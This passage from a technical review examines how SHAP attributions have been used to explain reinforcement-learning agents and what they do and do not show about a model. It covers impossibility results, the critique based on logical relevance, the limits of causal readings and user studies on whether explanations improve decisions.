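4. Run DeepSHAP or Kernel SHAP on each state.
5. Plot the attributions over time, or average their absolute values over many states to rank the features.

These steps produce a plot whether or not the attributions are accurate, so much depends on what else the researchers did to check them.

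### A scheduling agent and two hypotheses

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI*, Fischer, Hüsener and colleagues (2024) studied an agent that plans production for a German maker of household appliances. One station makes eight types of semi-finished product, which wait in a buffer until one of four assembly stations needs them. At each step the agent picks a type and the station makes 50 units of it. The agent's inputs include the demand for each type, how long the stock of each will last, how full the buffer is and which type the station made last.

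The reward function penalises "criticality", which is a product's demand over the next 24 hours divided by how long its stock will last. It also penalises the work of setting up the station for a different product.

Fischer and colleagues argue that explanations of neural networks often rest on plots and single examples that cannot be falsified. They therefore stated two hypotheses before testing the attributions. The first was that high demand for a product, or low stock of it, should count in favour of making it. The second was that having just made the product should also count in favour. They then applied DeepSHAP to each action over 103 recorded decisions, in which the agent made only four of the eight products.

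DeepSHAP's attributions broadly matched the hypotheses. For product 5, which the agent made most often, low stock and having just made it both counted in favour of making it. Low stock of product 1 counted against making product 5, since product 1 might soon run out. DeepSHAP's results also fitted the hypotheses in a second week of data. Gradient × input agreed for products 1 and 5, but its attributions for the rarer products were too small to interpret, and in the second week they conflicted with each other.

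But the two hypotheses are hard to refute, because together they can explain an attribution of either sign. If having just made product 5 counts against making it again, Fischer and colleagues can say that another product had become critical. If a well-stocked product gets a positive attribution, they can say that continuing to make it saves setup work.

A stricter test would predict the sign of the attribution for each state in advance. At one point, product 5 had a criticality of 0 and product 8 had 1.098, and the agent switched to product 8. By the researchers' reasoning, having just made product 5 should count against making more of it in that state, so a positive attribution would refute the prediction.

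The researchers also based the hypotheses partly on statistics from the same 103 decisions. Some of the patterns they found only reflect the production order. For example, the agent switched to product 1 only from product 5, and DeepSHAP showed that having just made product 5 favoured product 1. Counting which product follows which would have shown the same thing. The researchers preferred DeepSHAP to gradient × input partly because it matched the hypotheses more often, which is a good reason only if the hypotheses are true of this agent.

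They also had to explain a rebuilt copy of the network, which chose differently from the original in five cases. They didn't measure how faithful the attributions were to either network.

### A compressor controller with direct tests

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to control three compressors that supply air to a tool factory. They trained it in a simulation based on measurements from the real system. The agent's inputs are the air pressure, forecasts of demand for the next few seconds and the current level of each compressor, and it outputs a setpoint for each compressor. On one representative day of factory data, it used about 4% less energy than the existing controller.

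The researchers explained the sum of the three setpoints in 120 random states, with 1,024 random states as the background set. Pressure had the largest attributions, usually followed by the first forecast. Low pressure and high expected demand both raised the sum, as an engineer would want.

They then held the pressure at one of five levels and raised the forecast from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity. At lower pressures the agent's output rose with forecast demand, and with three compressors it rose in steps as more of them switched on. This test measures how the output responds when an input is changed, so it doesn't rely on SHAP being right, and the result agrees with the sign of the forecast's attribution. But three of the five pressures were above the system's limit of 8 bar, where a competent agent should rarely operate.

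Average gradients over 800 random states gave a similar ranking to SHAP. The main exception was an agent with three compressors and three forecast values. SHAP ranked the level of one compressor above the first forecast, and the gradients gave the reverse order.

The researchers also applied SHAP to an agent after only five rounds of training. It ranked one compressor's current level as the most important input, ahead of pressure. They call this ranking incorrect and conclude that attributions are meaningful only for a competent agent. But the ranking may accurately describe how a bad agent behaves. An engineer looking for faults would want to know that a controller responds more to a compressor's current level than to the pressure.

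Their conclusion that compressor levels play a minor role is less secure, because they explained only the sum of the setpoints. Suppose that when compressor 1 is already running, the agent raises that compressor's setpoint by 0.4 and lowers compressor 2's by 0.4. The sum doesn't change, so compressor 1's level gets an attribution of zero, even though it affected how the agent divided the work between the compressors. Separate attributions for each setpoint would have shown this effect.

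Finally, they plotted attributions over time while demand or pressure followed a prescribed curve. The attributions of the varying input changed as the input did. Because the agent's actions couldn't affect the curve, these plots show a series of separate responses, not how the agent controls the pressure over time.

### Atari agents and unnamed features

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) studied agents that play the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner, and agents that land a simulated spacecraft. A network reduced each Atari screen to 16 numbers, and SHAP attributed the agent's choices to those numbers over 1,000 episodes per agent.

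One MsPacman agent took the same action in every state, and its SHAP attributions were close to zero. This is correct, because SHAP divides the change in output among the inputs, and the output barely changed. A list of the agent's actions would have shown the problem sooner.

For the other agents, the plots rank features with names such as F13. A reader can't tell whether F13 responds to a ghost, a wall or something else, and so can't compare the ranking with what a good player would look at. The spacecraft agents are easier to interpret because their inputs are physical quantities such as speed and angle.

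Qian and colleagues also trained simple models to copy the agents. In MsPacman, a decision tree achieved almost the same return as two of the agents. They trained the tree on recorded states and actions, not on SHAP values, so its success isn't evidence that the attributions were right.

Judging an agent one state at a time can be misleading, because a few different choices can lead to quite different states later. For one spacecraft agent, a decision tree copy chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned 46% of its return. A logistic regression copy matched the agent in 73% of states and earned 198% of its return.

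### Earlier work on drones, robots and cars

*Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for UAV Autonomous Navigation* (He, Nabil and Song, 2020) used DeepSHAP on a simulated drone that flies around large stones to reach a goal. The drone's inputs are a depth image and six numbers, including its speed and the distance and direction of the goal. Its outputs are its forward, climbing and turning speeds. The single baseline was a drone at the start of a flight, 70 metres from the goal and facing it, with no obstacles in view.

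The researchers turned the attributions into short texts and heat maps. At one point, the text described the agent's action as slowing down, climbing and turning right. The attributions linked this action to the image, and the heat map highlighted the edge of a stone. Across 20 flights, the direction of the goal had the largest attributions for turning.

These texts are easy to misread because they describe the action relative to the baseline, where the network commands a forward speed of 3.71 metres per second. "Slow down" means that the network commands a speed below 3.71 metres per second, whatever the drone's current speed. For example, the text for the first moment of one flight included "slow down", although the drone had only just taken off.

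At the baseline, with the goal straight ahead and nothing in the way, the network still commands a right turn of about 4 degrees per second, which may be a flaw. The attributions can't show this turn because it is part of the base value.

In a study by Lei He and colleagues, a drone reached its goal in about 75% of tests, but the explanations didn't identify why the other flights failed. The researchers admit that some of the explanations made no sense. They planned to use the explanations to improve the agent, but when they retrained it, they did so to prepare it for a real drone. *Robust Adversarial Attacks Detection based on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) later applied DeepSHAP to another drone's decisions in work on detecting attacks on such agents.

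In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) explained the behavior of a real robot arm that moves a lever to a chosen angle. The arm's eight inputs are its three joint angles, how far its gripper is open, the gripper's horizontal and vertical distances from the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. Its four outputs move the joints and open or close the gripper.

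The joint angles largely determine where the gripper is, so these inputs carry overlapping information. Kernel SHAP ignores this link. Causal SHAP uses it by modeling how the absent features would change if someone set the present ones. Like conditional Shapley values, it can credit a joint angle that the network doesn't use directly, but it does so because moving the joint would move the gripper.

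The real attributions followed this pattern. When the robot pulled the lever, Kernel SHAP gave the two distances more than half of the total attribution for three of the four outputs, while causal SHAP gave more to the joints. Remman and colleagues found the causal version more intuitive, because a controller needs the positions of the joints it moves.

Causal SHAP didn't always match their intuition, though. When the robot grasped the lever, causal SHAP ranked the lever's angle last overall, which they call curious because the robot needs the lever's position. They had listed that angle last in the causal order, so some of its credit probably went to the features before it. They explained only three moments and had no independent test, so the study shows that the two methods differ but not which is more useful.

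SHAP has also helped researchers choose an agent's inputs. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an experiment by Cui and colleagues on a car that follows another and decides whether to slow down, hold its speed or accelerate. They used SHAP to see how the distance between the cars and their speeds affected this decision, and to simplify the set of inputs. Researchers can test such a choice of inputs by retraining the agent without the dropped ones.

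### Raw outputs and chosen actions

An agent's network often outputs numbers that a later step converts into an action, so a feature can get credit for changing an output even when the action stays the same. In the robot studied by Remman and colleagues, the gripper opens if the fourth output is zero or more and closes if it is negative. While the robot pushed the lever with a closed gripper, all but one of the features had negative attributions for this output. Remman and colleagues interpreted this as most aspects of the situation contributing to the robot keeping its gripper closed.

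But suppose the output is −0.2 in a baseline state and −0.9 now. SHAP divides the difference of −0.7 among the features, although the gripper is closed in both states. If it would also be closed for every mixture of the two states, every feature's attribution for the action itself is zero. The same mismatch can occur with the factory's fixed-speed compressor, which switches on at about 50%. A feature that raises its setpoint from 0.1 to 0.4 gets an attribution of 0.3, even though the compressor stays off.

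Agents that choose from a list of actions pose a similar problem. If a nearby obstacle lowers the Q-values of turning left and turning right by 3 each, the obstacle gets a large attribution for both actions but doesn't affect the choice between them. The user can avoid this by explaining the difference between the chosen action's Q-value and the runner-up's. Because Shapley values are additive, this only requires subtracting the runner-up's attributions from the chosen action's.

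Explaining the number assigned to an action is worse than explaining either kind of score, because these numbers mean little. When Qian and colleagues fitted a linear regression to the action numbers in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions, the resulting policy received almost no reward.

An agent's raw outputs show how close it was to acting differently. For example, gripper outputs of −0.01 and −0.9 both close the gripper, but only −0.01 is close to the point where the gripper would open instead.

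### States from the agent's own runs

Random states and states from the agent's own episodes can also give different rankings. Suppose a controller's output is 2d − 5p, where d is the expected demand and p the pressure's distance from its target. In random states, d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and p between −0.3 and 0.3. When the agent runs, d varies as before, but the agent keeps p between −0.03 and 0.03. The table shows the average size of each attribution when the explained states and the background set come from the same source.

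| Source of the states | Demand | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| The agent's own episodes | 0.5 | 0.075 |

Pressure ranks first with random states. It ranks a distant second with the agent's own states, because the agent controls pressure so well that it hardly varies. Random states are useful for learning how the network would respond to unusual conditions, while the agent's own states are better for learning what made its output vary in normal use.

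Changing only the background set can also change the attributions a lot. A study by He and colleagues compared every state with one in which the drone was 70 metres from its goal. If the background set were instead typical states from a whole flight, a drone halfway to the goal would be at about the average distance, so its distance would probably get little credit.

Another drawback of recorded states is that neighbouring ones are nearly identical. The drone made ten decisions per second, so the 2,858 states from its 20 flights contain much less information than 2,858 independent ones. If the background set includes moments just before and after the explained state, these baselines also pull the attributions towards zero. Remman and colleagues avoided this by leaving the explained episodes out of the background set. Kernel SHAP could still create impossible arm configurations by combining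 joint angles from one moment with a gripper position from another.

### Did the explanations improve agents or help people?

Researchers tended to explain odd attributions after the fact. Bezold and colleagues found that the fixed-speed compressor's level often lowered the total output when the machine was off. They suggested that even its minimum output might exceed a low demand, but advised caution. Fischer and colleagues found that high long-term demand for product 1 favoured making product 8, and suggested that product 8 was more urgent. Both findings would be easy to test by changing only the relevant input in the recorded states and running the network again.

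None of the scheduling, compressor, drone or lever studies reports using SHAP to find a misused input and then correcting the problem. Fischer and colleagues describe the closest case, in which Rezazadeh, Chergui and Mangues-Bafalluy (2023) trained an agent to allocate resources in a communications network. They added a reward based partly on SHAP values to make the agent's decisions more certain, and the agent performed better than a standard one. This shows that SHAP values can be useful in training, but an extra reward can help even if the attributions behind it are inaccurate.

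There is even less evidence that SHAP helps people understand agents. A review by Milani and colleagues, cited by Fischer and colleagues, found that papers on explaining agents rarely assess whether people understand the explanations. Qian and colleagues asked 50 people to work out an action from the decision tree and rate their trust in it. This tested whether people could follow the tree's rules, but didn't test whether SHAP plots helped them.

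*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested something closer to a SHAP plot. The study showed 124 people an agent playing a simple strategy game, along with saliency maps of what it focused on, bars showing the types of reward it expected, both, or neither. Only people given both explanations understood the agent significantly better than those given neither. Feature attributions may therefore also need to come with information about the rewards the agent expects.

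Newer tools make SHAP easier to use but don't test whether its explanations help people. *TalkToAgent* (2025), for example, lets people ask a language model which features influenced an agent's decisions, and uses DeepSHAP to answer. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people for a different kind of explanation. The trial tests whether people who receive the explanations are better at identifying why an agent failed, which an engineer would also want from a SHAP plot.

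## Does a large SHAP value show that a feature matters?

Suppose an applicant's income has the largest SHAP value of any feature in a bank's model. "Income matters" could then mean that a different income would have changed the score, that the decision depended on the income, or that income affects whether people repay their loans. A SHAP value is a feature's share of the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output, and none of these claims follows from it without further evidence.

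### Would changing the feature change the output?

People often take a positive SHAP value to mean that raising the feature would raise the output, and a value near zero to mean that changing the feature would have no effect. For example, *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites researchers who studied cancer drug trials and took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a rule about who could join a trial had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

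A model f with one feature, x, is enough to show the problem. The background set has two people, one with x = −2 and one with x = 2, so the SHAP value at x = 0 is f(0) minus the average of f(−2) and f(2). The table shows three such models, each made of straight lines between the points listed.

| Model | f(−2) | f(−1) | f(0) | f(1) | f(2) | SHAP value at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising at 0 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
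| Falling at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | +1 |
| Flat at 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

The SHAP value uses only the outputs at −2, 0 and 2, so it doesn't depend on how the model behaves between those points. DeepSHAP and integrated gradients also give +1 for all three models, because local accuracy determines the attribution when there is only one feature. Conversely, the SHAP value can change even if the model responds to small changes exactly as before. It would double if the rising model returned −4 instead of −2 at x = −2.

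Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen at any input, and for any two kinds of local behaviour a user might want to distinguish. Suppose a user who sees the +1 guesses "rising" with probability p. The user then correctly guesses "rising" for the rising model with probability p, and correctly avoids that guess for the falling model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the user ignored the attribution and tossed a coin. In the general theorem, each probability is replaced by its lowest value over all models with the relevant behaviour, and the sum never exceeds 1.

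It covers every method that satisfies local accuracy and a linearity condition. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The background set includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
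- The model could have either behaviour inside that range and follow a few straight pieces outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this.

A linear model can't, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A user who knows that the model is linear can recover a feature's weight by dividing its SHAP value by the difference between the feature's value and its average, unless that difference is zero.

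This is a worst-case result, and a trained network may be far from the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also asked how often an attribution has the wrong sign, using simple models axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. With n = 2, the input x = 1, and background values that average 0 and whose squares average 0.6, the SHAP value is 0.4a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

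The paper puts the error rate for this family at a quarter or more whenever the background average of xⁿ is between ½ and 1. This is true only with a further condition, such as background values that average zero, because with n = 2 and a single baseline of 0.75, the signs differ only about 2.5% of the time.

The experiments with real data are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For changes of up to 10% of a feature's range, they tested whether attributions could be used to predict if raising the feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than chance in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tables, but on the images, where each feature was a single pixel, every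 method was close to chance.

These questions favour gradients because they concern small changes, while SHAP compares the input with a background that may be far away. *InstaSHAP* (2025), which relates SHAP to models built from separate functions of each feature, argues mainly that the tests treat a SHAP value as a slope when it is a height. Its example is cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At x₁ = ¼, the SHAP value of x₁ is zero because cos(2πx₁) is at its average, yet the output is as sensitive to x₁ there as it ever gets.

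*InstaSHAP* adds that a user can answer all of these questions by moving one feature and recomputing the SHAP values at each point. That is true, but the SHAP values at each point add up to the output minus a constant, so the user could answer them by observing the output alone.

When features interact, the change in a feature's own SHAP value doesn't fully show how much moving that feature changes the output. In Kumar and colleagues' product of two features, each gets half of the output, so moving one changes its SHAP value by only half as much as it changes the output. *InstaSHAP* calls interactions the true limitation of SHAP. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports a related impossibility result for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and proposes giving attributions to groups instead.

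With some baselines, a feature that affects the output can also get a SHAP value of zero. Sarpong and Commey use the model x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (1, 0), x₂ gets all the credit and x₁ gets zero, although changing x₁ to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model. To test whether a model responds to a feature, a user can give the feature random values within the range of interest and see whether the output changes. If the output never changes by more than the feature does, and some increase of up to 0.05 in the feature changes the output by 0.01, then the output differs from its current value over at least a fifth of that range. Eleven random values from the range therefore have a better than 90% chance of revealing the response.

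The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten features and similar limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time. Auditors have another reason to run such tests, because a developer can design a model so that its explanations conceal what it uses.

### Is the feature needed for the decision?

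In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva showed that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero, and that an irrelevant feature can have a larger Shapley value than a relevant one. Under their logic-based definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features that guarantees the output. A set guarantees the output if fixing its features at their actual values keeps the output the same whatever values the other features take, and it is minimal if no smaller part of it does so.

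Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two yes-or-no features.

| x₁ | x₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The input to explain is (1, 1). The output is 1 whenever x₁ is 1, whatever the value of x₂, so x₂ is irrelevant. Changing only x₁ would raise the output to 1.5.

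To compute the SHAP values, we treat all four rows as equally likely. The expected output is 0.75 with nothing known, 1 with x₁ known, 1.25 with x₂ known and 1 with both known. x₁ adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0, even though it is the only feature that could change this output. x₂ adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so it gets all the credit, with a SHAP value of 0.25.

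Comparing the input with one row at a time shows where these numbers come from. Against (0, 0), x₁ gets +0.5 and x₂ gets +1, because turning on x₂ while x₁ is still 0 raises the output by 2. Against (0, 1), x₁ gets −0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Against the other two rows, both get 0. The average for x₁ is therefore zero because its two effects cancel, while all the credit for x₂ comes from the comparison with (0, 0), where x₂ does affect the output.

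*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in functions of any number of yes-or-no features, but leaves how common such functions are to later research. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that the examples are toys by pointing to their vast number, but this doesn't show that trained models behave the same way. Létoffé and colleagues have since added a continuous model with numerical features, in which the relevant feature again gets 0 and the irrelevant one gets 0.5.

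#### A different characteristic function

At first, the critics rejected Shapley values for explaining models altogether. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) suggested that the trouble came from counting sets of features that shouldn't count. By 2025, in *The Explanation Game* (2025), they were keeping the Shapley value and proposing a new definition of the scores. Their characteristic function is

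$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if keeping the features in } S \text{ guarantees the output}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

In the truth table, x₁ now gets 1 and x₂ gets 0. With this function, a feature's Shapley value is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

Unlike SHAP values, the repaired scores don't show whether a feature raised or lowered the output, or by how much, because they are never negative and always add up to 1. For numerical outputs, the user also has to decide how large a change in the output must be to count. Suppose the model is 100x₁ + 0.001x₂, both features are 0 or 1, and the input is (1, 1). If any change counts, the guarantee requires both features, so each gets ½. If only changes above 0.01 count, x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets 0.

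These scores are also hard to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no score that respects relevance can be computed quickly in general. The critics' software, nuSHAP, estimates the scores by sampling. For complex models, it uses only a sample of inputs, which can be the training data, to check whether fixing some features guarantees the output. With the training data as the sample, a feature whose value appears in no other row would seem to guarantee the output by itself.

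Létoffé and colleagues compared the two tools' feature rankings on ten tabular datasets and on handwritten digits, using a score that is 1 when the top features match perfectly. When they ranked SHAP values by size, ignoring sign, the average score was 0.84 on the iris dataset and 0.69 on another small one, but 0.08 on one of the larger tables and 0.00 on the digits. They conclude that the tools are essentially uncorrelated. That conclusion fits the digits much better than the small tables. The disagreement doesn't show which tool is wrong, because the tools compute different quantities.

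#### Is relevance what SHAP measures?

One could object that SHAP was never meant to measure logical relevance. Létoffé and colleagues call a score misleading when it doesn't match relevance, so any method that measures something else counts as misleading under their definition.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, give this reply a more general basis. They define several kinds of irrelevance, including when the model ignores a feature, when predictions would be just as good without it, and when it has no causal effect. They argue that researchers should judge each method by the kind of irrelevance it targets. They also point out that Shapley's dummy axiom guarantees zero for a feature that adds nothing, but a feature can also get zero because its positive contributions to some sets cancel its negative contributions to others.

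"Needed" could also mean that predictions would be worse without the feature, and Shapley values don't reliably show this either. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which X₁ influences X₂, X₂ influences X₃, and X₃ influences the outcome. Once X₃ is known, X₁ adds nothing to the prediction. But Shapley values that divide up the reduction in the model's error still give X₁ a share, because it can help when X₃ is missing.

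The reply is right about what SHAP computes, but it doesn't justify the way people often read SHAP values. In the truth table, a reader who took the zero to mean that x₁ could be ignored would be wrong in both the ordinary and the logical sense. The dispute was still going in 2026. Létoffé and colleagues want researchers to reassess the most significant published conclusions that rely on SHAP. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, presented at a conference in July, Marques-Silva (2026) argued for moving from SHAP to nuSHAP. A reassessment makes most sense where a conclusion treats a feature as irrelevant because its SHAP value is small.

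### Does the feature cause the outcome?

SHAP explains a model's prediction, and a model can predict an outcome well without using the outcome's causes. Raskutti and colleagues give an example in which X causes M, M causes the outcome Y, and all three are always equal, so several models predict Y perfectly. Suppose X and M average 0 and are both 2 for the case we want to explain. The table gives the marginal SHAP values.

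| Model | SHAP value of X | SHAP value of M |
|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 2 |
| X | 2 | 0 |
| (X + M)/2 | 1 | 1 |

Raising X by 1 would raise Y by 1 whichever model we use, but the SHAP value of X ranges from 0 to 2, depending on which of these equally accurate models training happens to produce.

Conditional values are 1 for each feature in all three models, but they don't reveal the causes either. Suppose instead that M causes both X and Y. Changing X would have no effect on Y, but the data would look exactly the same, so every SHAP value would stay the same.

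The same caution applies to the model that predicted deaths from US health survey data and linked higher weight to lower risk. Illness can cause both weight loss and death, so the SHAP values for weight don't show that gaining weight would help anyone live longer.

Janzing and colleagues defended marginal values on causal grounds, but they meant how the numbers fed into the algorithm affect its output. *InstaSHAP* contrasts this engineer's question of what causes the model to change its prediction with the scientist's question of what causes the outcome. Causal Shapley values, which Remman and colleagues used on a robot arm, account for how features influence each other. But the user has to specify those influences, and the values still divide up the model's prediction rather than the outcome.

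Researchers need an experiment or defensible assumptions about causes to learn how a feature affects the outcome itself. Raskutti and colleagues show that if a feature's values are assigned at random, as in a clinical trial, the feature is statistically related to the outcome if and only if it has a causal effect on it. This result follows from the random assignment and does not depend on SHAP values.

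### Do SHAP values improve people's decisions?

An explanation could be useful even if people can't draw strict conclusions from it. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. The participants completed 3,735 reviews, judging whether cases from five datasets, including real card payments, were a risk. They saw either no explanation or the four largest attributions from one of eight versions of Shapley values, without knowing which version.

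The table shows results for five of the versions. Each number is the odds of a correct decision, or of higher confidence, divided by the odds when people had no explanation, so 1 means no difference.

| Version | Correct decision | Higher confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 |
| Baseline of averages | 1.05 | 1.49 |
| Marginal, absent values from the same row | 0.76 | 1.11 |
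| Marginal, absent values drawn separately | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 |

None of the eight versions significantly changed people's accuracy, but three clearly raised their confidence: the baseline of averages, conditional values, and a version that compares the case with altered copies that would get a different prediction. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its performance justifies. Higher confidence without higher accuracy is a worrying sign of this bias, though the study didn't track people's decisions over time.

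The study doesn't rule out a moderate benefit. For marginal values with separate draws, the 95% interval for the odds ratio of a correct decision, compared with no explanations, runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who is right 70% of the time without explanations would be right between about 65% and 80% of the time with them.

It also offers little evidence on whether SHAP helps people notice a model's mistakes. Participants did much worse when the model's score was further from the truth, but the reported effects of the explanations are averages over all cases. A test of error detection would need to compare people with and without explanations on the cases the model gets wrong.

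Popular numerical tests of explanations didn't predict what people found useful. Explanations that used a baseline of zeros did best on one common ablation test, but people called them confusing most often, and they made the median review about 16% longer. People rated marginal values with separate draws as the clearest, even though separate draws break more of the links between features than draws from the same row do. People were less confident when explanations concentrated credit on fewer features, although researchers often assume shorter explanations are easier to use.

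In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people guessed an image's class from an explanation, over 976 trials. They were right 81.6% of the time with the SHAP library's PartitionExplainer, 89.7% with the paper's own method, and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, which isn't based on Shapley values. This tests whether people can recognise an object from the highlighted parts, so an explanation could do well by outlining the object clearly, even if the model had relied on the background.

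Other kinds of explanation have sometimes helped. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two experiments in which people worked with an AI system to spot deceptive texts or to judge whether texts were positive or negative. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about deceptive texts, but explanations could add much less on the other task because of what people could already do without them. The paper suggests first testing people without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they lack. A fraud team could do the same before adding SHAP values to its screens.
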